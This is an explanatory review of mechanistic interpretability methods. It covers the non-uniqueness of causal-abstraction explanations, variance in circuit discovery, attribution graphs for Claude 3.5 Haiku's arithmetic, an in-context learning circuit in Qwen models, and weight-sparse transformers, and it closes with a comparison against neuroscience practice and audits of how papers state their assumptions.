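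Practice falls short of the theorem in one respect. An algorithm that only copies the first object at its intermediate step stayed near 50% accuracy on the pairs task with every kind of map. The network's activity seemed to contain the needed information, so the flexible map was probably not flexible enough to use it.

### Restricting the map

One response is to allow only linear maps. Each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activity, so information that a linear map can extract is easy for the network to use. The Pythia results give this some support. The largest model began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps, and accuracy with linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance. With the most flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot turn it into a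 formal argument. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

Linear maps would also miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the activity's direction encodes a symbol and its magnitude encodes the symbol's position. In 2025 they knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model.

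Requiring linear maps prevents the extreme case in which every explanation fits, but it does not guarantee a unique explanation. In the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues matched variables directly to units, without any rotation, and still found many perfect alignments.

Another response is to weigh the accuracy of a map against its complexity. In the largest Pythia model, perfect alignment required a complex map early in training, but simpler maps were enough later. The complexity required may reflect something about the model. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, and the same problem is unresolved for probes. Researchers can at least use randomised copies of the network as a baseline.

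Geiger and colleagues favour a third response, asking whether an explanation generalises. They accept the theorem and compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that under loose definitions of "implementing" a program, almost any physical system implements almost any program. They also point out that an experimenter can learn from even a contrived map how to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. Many philosophers regard such control as the mark of a good causal explanation.

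They illustrate their remaining doubt with another system for comparing pairs. One of its parts records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses this record. A second part works out the final answer directly from all four inputs. A researcher could infer from these two parts whether the second pair matches, and so could use a suitable map to find both *B*₁ and *B*₂ in the system. But to set *B*₁ to "match", the researcher has to rewire the second part so that it depends only on the second pair. Many people would hesitate to say that this system compares each pair and then compares the results.

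For a fixed set of inputs, Geiger and colleagues find it hard to say what is wrong with the contrived explanation. They think the problem appears when the inputs change. Suppose a child has learned to do the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. The same procedure should work with arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. An explanation that captures how the child does the task should predict this. The same standard can apply to language models. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer correctly when the wording of a task changed, for example when a question about a price used a different currency.

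An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this proposal. They trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. The same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names. Testing on new examples of the same kind is therefore too weak, and the test inputs need to differ from the training inputs in some way that the proposed algorithm treats as irrelevant.

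### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Networks with six hidden units might have more explanations, relative to what they do, than realistic networks have. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models read a series of unrelated words that ended by repeating its first five words, and had to predict the word that had followed those five the first time.

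The team ran this task with words from four frequency bands and with a mixture of all four. They used ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, to find three circuits for each of these five conditions in each model, for a total of 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average only 36.6% of their combined connections, and two from the same band shared only 38.5%. The band had a small but detectable influence on which connections ACDC kept, but most of the variation arose even when the band stayed the same. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

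The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered:

- **Shared connections.** Connections found in all five conditions recovered 14–71% of the full circuits' accuracy. In the four models above 70 million weights, including every connection found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap.
- **Transfer.** The team added the connections found in only one condition to those found in all five. This improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81–97% as much as in the condition where ACDC had found them.
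- **Interchange interventions.** The team replaced activity at the end of one series with activity from a series in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the second series at least 94% of the time, and using a different band made almost no difference. The same swap in the earliest layers never had this effect, so the result depended on intervening at the right stage.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch "phantom specialization", because the circuits look specialised but do not seem to compute different things. They found the same pattern in a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement.

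In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were correct on 92.1% of the series with more common words, but circuits found with more common words were correct on only 71.7% of the series with rarer ones. The team attributes this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the others. That is plausible, but it means the circuits are not fully interchangeable, even if the whole model handles both kinds of word in the same way.

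A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. As a positive control, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue required the network to copy a word from the text, and the other required it to ignore the text and give a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of the networks used different parts for the two rules, and the method for finding and comparing circuits then detected differences in both structure and function. Copying and remembering are very different operations, though, so the control does not show that the tests would detect a subtler difference. The team also compared only connections between whole components, so the processing of rare and common words might still involve different features within a component.

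### Why circuits can differ when the computation does not

In the four-unit network with output = C and (A or B), a search for a small faithful circuit keeps only one of A and B, whichever it tries to remove second. The same network can therefore yield two different circuits, depending on the order of removal. In a large model, small differences between text samples could change many such choices.

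The same example shows why the connections common to all conditions performed poorly in the largest model. The only unit common to both circuits is C, which can't produce the output alone. A connection can be part of the mechanism without appearing in every run. Keeping the connections that appear in most runs excludes fewer of them, but it can still miss a route with many substitutes.

These circuits each describe part of one larger mechanism, so they do not contradict each other. Some of the apparent ambiguity therefore comes from asking for a small circuit that is faithful rather than one that is complete.

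The way researchers test circuits can also hide the differences. Many studies preserve every outgoing connection from each component in a circuit, including those the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the connections common to all conditions, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, so an incomplete circuit could look nearly perfect.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate three kinds of variation in searches for circuits. The first appears when researchers repeat a search with new prompts of the same kind. Part of this variation comes from the search method and can be reduced. One search method, EAP-IG, estimates a connection's importance by changing the input gradually from one prompt to another and averaging the connection's influence over the steps. Their method, CEAP, gives more weight to steps in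 which the connection's own activity changes more. CEAP's circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

The circuit found can also change when researchers rephrase the prompts. On a verb-agreement task in GPT-2 small, circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to the sentence template. They overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that different templates activate different circuits, and that it may be impossible to find a single circuit that covers every way of phrasing a task.

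Low overlap alone cannot establish that circuits differ in function, as the work on word frequency shows. In that work, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands, whereas the circuits for different templates formed clearly separate groups. Random variation between searches is therefore a less likely explanation for the templates. Wu and colleagues also describe a case in which a patch meant to favour plural verbs, applied to a circuit found on one prompt, made the model favour singular verbs on another. This is evidence of a difference in function, but it is only one example. Testing each template's circuits on all the other templates, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for word frequency, would give a clearer answer.

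The remaining kind of variation is in a circuit's scores on individual prompts, and much of it comes from the way researchers calculate the score. Wu and colleagues measure "unfaithfulness" as

|1 − (change in the circuit's output / change in the model's output)|

The score compares how much the model's preference and the circuit's preference change between two contrasting prompts, and a perfect circuit scores 0. If the model's preference changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the difference is only 0.20, but dividing it by the model's change gives a score of 20. In the experiments, the worst scores usually occurred on prompts where the model's output barely changed, so a very bad score on one prompt is weak evidence that the circuit is missing something important.

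### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers see no need for a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss, but do not fully adopt, the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control a network. They note that classical mechanics has two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian. These describe a system using different quantities but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

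Some rival explanations of a network agree about everything anyone could test. For example, two XOR formulas may differ only in how they label 0 and 1, and choosing between them would add nothing. Other rivals agree only on the tests that researchers have run so far. The clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition predict the same outputs for an intact network but different outputs once it is damaged, so anyone who cares about prediction has a practical reason to find out which explanation is right.

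The ability to control a network's behavior is by itself a weaker standard, as the experiments on editing facts showed. A flexible enough map can even make an untrained network follow an algorithm, but that does not justify claiming the network was already carrying it out.

It is reasonable to require that the evidence rule out every rival explanation except those that make the same predictions about every input and intervention the claim covers. Explanations that differ only in notation then count as equivalent, and how hard the requirement is to meet depends on the claim. It is easier to show that some part of a network carries the answer to "does the first pair match?" than to show exactly which gates compute it.

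Méloux and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the number of explanations that fit the same network. Researchers could require an algorithm to account for all of the network's activity, give causal evidence for every part they leave out, and combine several kinds of test. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, so choosing the simplest would not be enough. Some ambiguity may be unavoidable in large networks, where searching through all possible circuits would take too much computation.

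## Partial explanations of larger language models

The explanation of modular addition covers every input its network can receive. Nobody has an equally complete explanation of a large language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. An explanation of one part of a model can still be well supported, but researchers have to show which part it covers and how much the rest contributes.

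### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a method for tracing how a language model produces a particular next word. A single unit in a model often responds to many unrelated things, so they built their explanations from features instead. To obtain these features, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate the model's MLP layers using only a few active features at a time. Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and contributes to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each position in a text.

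The method has five steps:

1. **Replace the MLP layers.** The transcoder takes their place, which gives a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of test prompts.
2. **Correct the errors.** For one chosen prompt, the researchers calculate how far the transcoder's output differs from each MLP layer's real output, and add the difference back as an error term. They also hold the attention patterns at their original values.
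3. **Draw the graph.** An arrow from one feature to another has a strength of *a* × *w*, where *a* is the first feature's activity and *w* is the weight between them. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
4. **Prune it.** The researchers keep the features and arrows with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
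5. **Intervene on the original model.** They change the activity of chosen features and check whether the effects match the graph.

After the second step, the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence for the explanation, since it would occur even with a poor transcoder. If an MLP layer's output is 5 and the features account for 3, the error term is 2, and the graph does not explain where the 2 came from.

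The team measured the influence of these errors with two scores. The first is the share of input to the important features that comes from the prompt or other features rather than from errors. The second is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. If errors supply 20% of the input at each of three successive steps, the first score is 80% but the second is 0.8³, or 51%. One of the published example graphs scored 80% and 61%. The graphs for some prompts are much worse. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malicious software that was written in scrambled text, almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

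### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" contains several parallel routes. One deals with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed "lookup" features for that combination, which feed features for sums ending in 5. Other routes estimate the size of the sum with different degrees of precision. One of them puts it at around 92, which combined with the last digit of 5 gives 95.

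Something like the lookup features has to exist, because a feature that only adds up its inputs cannot detect a particular sum in one step. Suppose a feature is active whenever *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*) exceeds a threshold, and that it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four terms, *f*(1), *f*(2), *g*(3) and *g*(4), so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, although neither adds up to 5.

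To test the graph, the team reversed the sign of groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and kept the attention patterns fixed:

| Features reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Number ending in 6 | Suppresses the last-digit route but mostly spares the size estimate; the answer becomes 98 |
| Number ending in 9 | Suppresses the last-digit route but mostly spares the size estimate; the answer becomes 91 |
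| Approximate size of either number | Suppresses the size estimate but spares the last-digit route |
| Lookup features for 6 and 9 | Spreads the answer over a range of about five numbers |

These results confirm that the original model has separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size, and that the answer depends on the last-digit route. The exact wrong answers are weaker evidence. Adding 9 to 9 would explain the answer of 98, but by the same reasoning the second intervention should have given 92, as Ameisen and colleagues point out.

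The interventions leave the finer details of the graph largely untested. The team changed many features at once, looked mainly at the direction of the effects, and usually chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. Reversing a feature also gives it a negative value, which it never has in ordinary use, so some effects could come from unnatural activity, as in the experiments with dormant pathways. The team also did not measure how much of the output its simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams deliberately leave out routine features, such as one that recognises a maths problem.

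Addition is also an unusually easy case for interpreting features. The researchers could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, whereas few tasks in ordinary language allow such a complete check. These tests exposed mistakes in the labels the researchers had given features after reading examples of text. For instance, they had mistaken a feature for adding 6 and 9 for a general feature for sums ending in 5.

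Holding attention fixed leaves another gap. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the original work, according to a joint review by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

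In broader checks, Ameisen and colleagues also found that one feature's influence on another in the graph correlated well (0.72) with how much the second changed when they ablated the first. When they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later but differed more with each further layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

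### Whether the features are the model's own

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output without working the way the layer does. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it leaves out real steps if the model strengthens the signal gradually across layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this problem in a small network with a known mechanism, where such transcoders could represent a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits that behaved the same way.

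The features also depend on how many the researchers choose to extract. Lin and Liu describe experiments in which Leask and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model, then inserted features from the larger dictionary into the smaller one. About a third of the larger dictionary's features were absent from the smaller one, which may mean that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Leask and colleagues also found that features from the larger dictionary could be broken down into combinations of features from the smaller one, which makes it hard to regard either set as the model's basic units.

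Ameisen and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for a feature that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku output the word "during". They wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with that word, and no feature was active on all of them. Larger transcoders split this function across even more specialised features. To deal with this, the researchers group related features by hand, so the parts named in a published diagram are partly their choice.

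Lin and Liu conclude that attributing causal effects to individual features is unjustified if there is no standard set of features. That seems too strong when researchers have intervened on the features. Reversing the features for a final digit of 6 changed the model's answer, and that result would hold even if another dictionary divided the same activity differently. Such differences between dictionaries do undermine the further claim that the model itself computes with those features.

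Ordinary units may also be more useful than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's own MLP units give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features. Units have the advantage of being actual parts of the model, though Ameisen and colleagues found them harder to interpret than transcoder features.

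### A circuit for learning from examples

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) proposed a circuit for a simple version of it. The prompt lists up to twelve sentences with made-up labels, such as "bar" after complaints and "foo" after compliments, and the model must label one more.

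The main model was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights and 1,152 attention heads. According to Gao and Gao, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", into the activity at the label that follows. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads attend to the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them. Another two dozen heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, counteract the most recent label.

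The measure of performance was the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. At a margin of 1, the right label is about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one. Replacing one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87, but replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08. This supports the claim that the stored information is the sentence's class and not its exact wording.

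Gao and Gao tested reproducing sufficiency at the final position of the prompt. They left a chosen set of heads unchanged there and replaced the output of every other head with its output on another prompt that used the same two labels. The model processed the rest of the prompt normally, so the test shows whether the chosen heads can read the stored classes and labels, but not whether they can store them.

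| Heads kept at the final position | Margin, labels like "foo" | Margin, labels like "quil" |
|---|---|---|
| All (the intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| Circuit of 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about 79 from the same layers | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| Circuit of 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set of 189 from the same layers | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

The random sets did no better than keeping no heads, so the choice of heads matters. Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. The figures in the table work out to 49% for one kind of label and 59% for the other. Replacing the remaining heads with their average output gives 60% and 77%.

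The larger circuit outperforms the intact model, but this does not make it more faithful, because a margin that is too high is also a mismatch. For labels like "foo", the 79-head circuit misses the model's margin by 0.28, the 189-head circuit by 0.89, and an empty circuit with no heads by only 0.69. The 189 heads still explain more than an empty circuit because they find the right label, but they omit heads that normally weaken the model's preference for it. They explain how the model retrieves the label better than they explain how strongly it prefers that label.

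Gao and Gao call the circuit complete in the layers that do the retrieval because removing the heads outside it in those layers does not lower the margin. This test is weaker than the completeness test for the GPT-2 name circuit, which also removed heads from inside the circuit.

The results also depended heavily on what replaced the missing heads. In an early version of the test, the replacement activity came from the same sentences with a different pair of made-up labels, so it still carried evidence about the right answer. With that replacement, the 79-head circuit seemed to beat the intact model by 0.49 on labels like "foo", but with a properly matched one it fell short by 0.28. When heads were replaced with their average output on ordinary text, the circuit, a random set and an empty set all gave about the same negative margin, so that comparison was uninformative.

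Gao and Gao repeated the work in other models. They identified the heads afresh in SmolLM3 and Llama, but for the version of Qwen trained to follow instructions they reused the original 189:

| Model | Heads kept | Change from the intact margin ("foo", "quil") | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 122 | +0.87, +1.01 | −0.71, −1.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 163 | +0.03, +0.75 | −0.26, −0.71 |
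| Qwen3-4B, instruction-trained | 189 | +0.43, +1.29 | −0.66, −1.15 |

Gao and Gao also found readers, brakes and a signal that switches retrieval on in Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, but some of the connections between parts did not replicate. Sixteen heads that detect repeated labels help produce the switching signal in all three model families. Ablating them on prompts with repeated labels lowered the margin in Qwen, as expected, but in SmolLM3 and Llama the effect on the answer did not follow the effect on the signal. They attribute this to other information the heads carry.

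The circuit accounts for less of the behaviour when the labels are meaningful words. Across several pairs of labels such as "animal" and "food", Qwen3-4B's margin averaged 5.40 when the labels were used correctly and 0.35 when they were swapped. Half the sum, 2.87, measures how far the model follows the examples, and half the difference, 2.52, measures how far it follows the words' ordinary meanings. The 189 heads preserved nearly all of the first part, but the second comes largely from outside the circuit. Nearly half of the margin on correctly labelled prompts therefore remains unexplained, even in a task with only two classes and short sentences.

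### Models trained with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such language models to write Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit could then exchange signals with only a few others, so it had less scope to mix unrelated signals.

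The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything else held at its average activity. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

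The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. An early layer produces one signal that indicates an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

Holding the rest of the model at its average activity tests whether the circuit is sufficient to reproduce the behavior. To test whether the circuit is necessary, the researchers ablated only its parts, and performance collapsed. They also tested their explanation of what a circuit computes by using it to predict errors. One model determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. If each opening bracket contributes 1, two brackets average 0.10 over 20 pieces of text but 0.05 over 40, the same as one bracket over 20. The model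 should therefore misclassify a long nested list as a simple one, and the full model did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same error, though this alone does not show that they use the same mechanism.

A search for the smallest working circuit can find one that the model does not use. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the "right" next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This circuit achieved more than 95% accuracy with about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".

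In another of Drori's tests, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search used only prompts in which one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the required performance. When both names had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right word, while the full model gave it 81% on average. Those circuits relied on a shortcut that was not the model's usual method.

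Drori set the parts missing from a circuit to zero, whereas OpenAI's team set them to their average activity. Drori acknowledges that using averages might have produced larger but more faithful circuits, so the results count against the search method more than against sparse training. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In that test, replacing an irrelevant part's activity with any value seen in training should make no difference, nor should swapping values that the explanation treats as equivalent.

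It is uncertain whether these findings carry over to ordinary models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to reach the same ability, so OpenAI's team does not expect them to match the most capable models. To study ordinary models, the team trained a sparse model alongside a small ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

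These experiments show that a sparse model can help researchers control an ordinary one. As with edited facts, this control does not establish that the ordinary model normally makes the choice in the same way. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests could explain many of the remaining weights in sparse models one by one, but not those in ordinary models. A stronger test of the bridges would be to translate a whole circuit into the ordinary model, ablate it there, and see whether the model fails at that task but still performs the others.

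## How the two fields compare

Interpretability researchers can alter and rerun their networks far more freely than neuroscientists can experiment on a brain. Neuroscientists have had more time to learn how interventions can mislead, and they check for some of those errors more routinely. The table compares the two fields using the cases described so far.

| Requirement | Neuroscience | AI interpretability |
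|---|---|---|
| Access to parts | Partial. Most experiments record a small share of the neurons, and the fly's wiring diagram leaves out causal strengths. | Complete. Researchers can read every weight and activation. |
| Precise, repeatable interventions | Limited. Drugs spread, light can excite unintended cells, and no trial repeats exactly. | Exact. Researchers can change one number and rerun the same input. |
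| Control of off-target effects | More established. Permanent lesions in finches showed that sudden silencing had exaggerated Nif's role. | Less routine. Patches can open dormant routes, and scores vary with the type of ablation. |
| Detection of compensation | Difficult. Monkeys recovered while LIP was silent, but nobody knows which neurons took over. | Easier. Holding other heads fixed exposed GPT-2's name movers despite their backups. |
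| Choice of units | Unsettled. A computation may belong to a population and not to single neurons. | Unsettled. Different dictionaries divide the same activity into different features. |
| Exclusion of rival models | Good in places. Silencing one or both hemispheres separated three accounts of motor planning in mice, but several accounts of normalisation survive. | Good in small networks. Damaging the input codes separated the clock from the pizza, but thousands of accounts fit one XOR network. |
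| New individuals or inputs | Usually several animals, but few tasks. | Usually many prompts, but often one trained network. |
| Known-answer controls | Rare. The microprocessor is the main example. | Available but not standard. Researchers can use random weights or built-in circuits. |

### What full access solves

A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same stimulus, so neuroscientists have to average over many trials and can miss small effects. In an artificial network, researchers can see exactly what an edit does on a given prompt in one run, but they still need many prompts to learn what it does in general.

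Partial recording is a more serious problem, because it can hide a common cause. Mehler and Kording (2018), in *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, argue that one unrecorded neuron could produce any relationship observed between two others. A hidden cause can even make excitation look like inhibition. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B, so that every two extra spikes per second from A add one from B. When the animal is attentive, A fires at 8 or 10 spikes per second and B at 2 or 3. When it is inattentive, A fires at 2 or 4 and B at 8 or 9. Anyone who ignores the animal's state will see B fire less when A fires more, and may conclude that A inhibits B.

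Researchers can correct statistically for a common cause of A and B if they measure it, or if they measure everything that carries A's influence to B. Mehler and Kording point out that, for many questions about the brain, either approach would require recording millions of neurons, whereas a typical experiment records a few hundred at most. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit and know the whole input, so they can measure any common cause.

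Redundancy remains a problem even with full access to a network, because it comes from the network rather than the instruments used to study it. Full access makes redundancy easier to study, but a large network still has too many combinations of parts to test them all.

Full access to a network also doesn't reveal which variables matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers can measure a network exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly and still not understand the network. The relevant variables are generally not single units or weights, so researchers have to propose candidates and test them, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

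Neuroscientists also have difficulty choosing between single units and populations when they explain a computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read features of a task from the population after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity can be a poor guide to its importance. But researchers have also found single units that respond to a recognisable concept and change the output when manipulated, so neither single units nor populations are always the right choice.

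Even with the variables settled, no amount of access can separate two explanations that agree about every possible intervention.

### Checks on the experiments

The rest of a network can react to an edit even when the edit is confined to one component and can't leak as a drug can into neighbouring tissue. Hu and colleagues compare finches after sudden neural silencing with language models whose later layers compensate for an ablated head. In both cases, the change in behaviour reflects the system's reaction as well as the function of the disabled part. Neuroscientists have learned to separate the two by comparing methods with different side effects, such as muscimol and a chemogenetic drug in monkeys. Interpretability researchers could do the same more often by repeating a test with zero, mean and resampling ablation and explaining any differences in the results.

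Neuroscientists usually test several animals, which helps show whether a result is peculiar to one brain, while an interpretability study may use thousands of prompts but only one trained network. Training the same network again from a different random start would be the closest equivalent to testing another animal. Researchers have done this with many small networks trained to do modular addition, but repeatedly training a large language model is expensive.

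Comparing networks also helps show which level of description is stable. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms in language-model circuits stay fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, even when different components carry them out. Similarly, sparse autoencoders trained separately may learn different individual features but find much the same subspaces, or sets of directions, in a network's activity.

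A thousand neurons from two mice are much weaker evidence about mice in general than one neuron from each of a thousand mice. Scientific American's *Statistical flaw punctuates brain research in elite journals* describes a survey of 314 neuroscience papers from 2012 and early 2013. In 53% of them, the data contained groups of related measurements, and none of those papers corrected for this adequately. Some of these papers probably reported effects that don't exist. Testing one language model on a thousand prompts raises the same problem if the claim is about language models in general.

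Known-answer controls are easier in AI because researchers can build a network around a known circuit. Neuroscientists can't build a brain that way, so they can instead test an analysis on a simulation, as Pospisil and colleagues did, but the simulation may leave out whatever makes the real brain difficult to analyze.

### Do researchers state their assumptions?

In an audit published in May 2026, Lin and Liu found that none of ten interpretability papers had a section on identification assumptions. One person read and coded the papers, which covered circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probes. The coder judged that none included a test that could have refuted an assumption, though three included an analysis of how their conclusions might change.

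Five of the ten audited papers used a good score, such as high faithfulness, as causal support without stating the assumptions that would justify it. Three others did so partly. The remaining two were written mainly to show how such scores can fail.

Two people then coded 30 papers independently and again found no section on identification assumptions. This adds almost no evidence, because they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show what sections a paper contains. They would probably have found none even if every paper had one. The result for the first ten is better evidence, since the coder searched the main texts.

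The two coders often disagreed. They agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed 77% of the time on whether a score had taken the place of an assumption, a kappa of 0.43. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that made this substitution, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. They interpret the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the coding rules may also have been unclear.

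Lin and Liu acknowledge that they chose the ten papers deliberately, so the audit cannot show how common the omission is in the field. Looking for a dedicated section is also a crude method, because researchers can examine an assumption without labelling it as one. For example, Wang and colleagues' completeness test showed that their GPT-2 circuit was incomplete, but the coder recorded neither a test nor a sensitivity analysis for their paper.

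Similar limits apply to the pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, which found that about half of interpretability claims could be read too strongly. A language model did most of the coding, and when seven models repeated it, their ratings of each claim's strength agreed only moderately. The share of claims that could be read too strongly was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so the short length of abstracts does not explain the wording. The share fell to 47% when Joshi and colleagues did not count conventional phrases such as "the circuit" against a claim.

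No comparable audit of neuroscience seems to exist, so there is no good evidence that neuroscientists do better. Critics within the field describe much the same habits. Mehler and Kording object to terms such as "functional connectivity" and "information flow", which sound causal but often describe correlations. Their examples include a sentence from Kording's own earlier work. Van Bree makes a similar complaint about how cognitive neuroscientists use the word "mechanism".

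Some neuroscience journals require "mechanistic insight", but *Causation in neuroscience* (Ross and Bassett, 2024) reports that authors and reviewers disagree about what this means. It might mean manipulating a cause, finding factors that are necessary and sufficient, or showing how a process unfolds. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same evidence meets the requirement.

### What researchers should have to show

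Lin and Liu borrow their proposal from economics, where researchers usually state the assumptions behind a causal claim. They want the abstract of an interpretability paper to say whether it makes such a claim and what strategy supports it. The main text would list the assumptions, say what evidence would count against each one, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. For the GPT-2 name circuit, one assumption would be that no route outside the circuit contributes to the behaviour. Lin and Liu recognise that the lists could become a formality, so they want reviewers to check that the tests are real.

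Some proposals leave researchers free to choose a causal framework. Joshi and colleagues want more precision, because a word like "circuit" can refer to different quantities in different papers. They ask researchers to state exactly what quantity they want to measure, which interventions they allow, and which explanations fit the evidence equally well. For example, "this layer controls refusal" might become "replacing this layer's activity with its activity on harmless prompts lowers the refusal rate on these 500 prompts by 30 points".

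Joshi and colleagues use two iron filings to illustrate why it matters which interventions are permitted. The filings look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. How finely researchers need to distinguish explanations also depends on their purpose. They may be able to steer a group of related concepts by finding just the directions those concepts share in a network's activity, but to edit one piece of knowledge they need to separate it from the others.

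Hu and colleagues focus on how an investigation should progress. They set out five steps:

1. Treat the choice of neurons, features, circuits or populations as a hypothesis.
2. Show that the system uses the information found there.
3. Work out what each part does, beyond showing that it matters.
4. Find out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same across conditions and networks, and reconsider the original choice if necessary.

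Researchers can take the steps in any order and return to earlier ones, and at each step they should ask how much the result depends on how it was measured. Someone could still stop after the second step, but the steps would make clear that the part's operation was still unknown.

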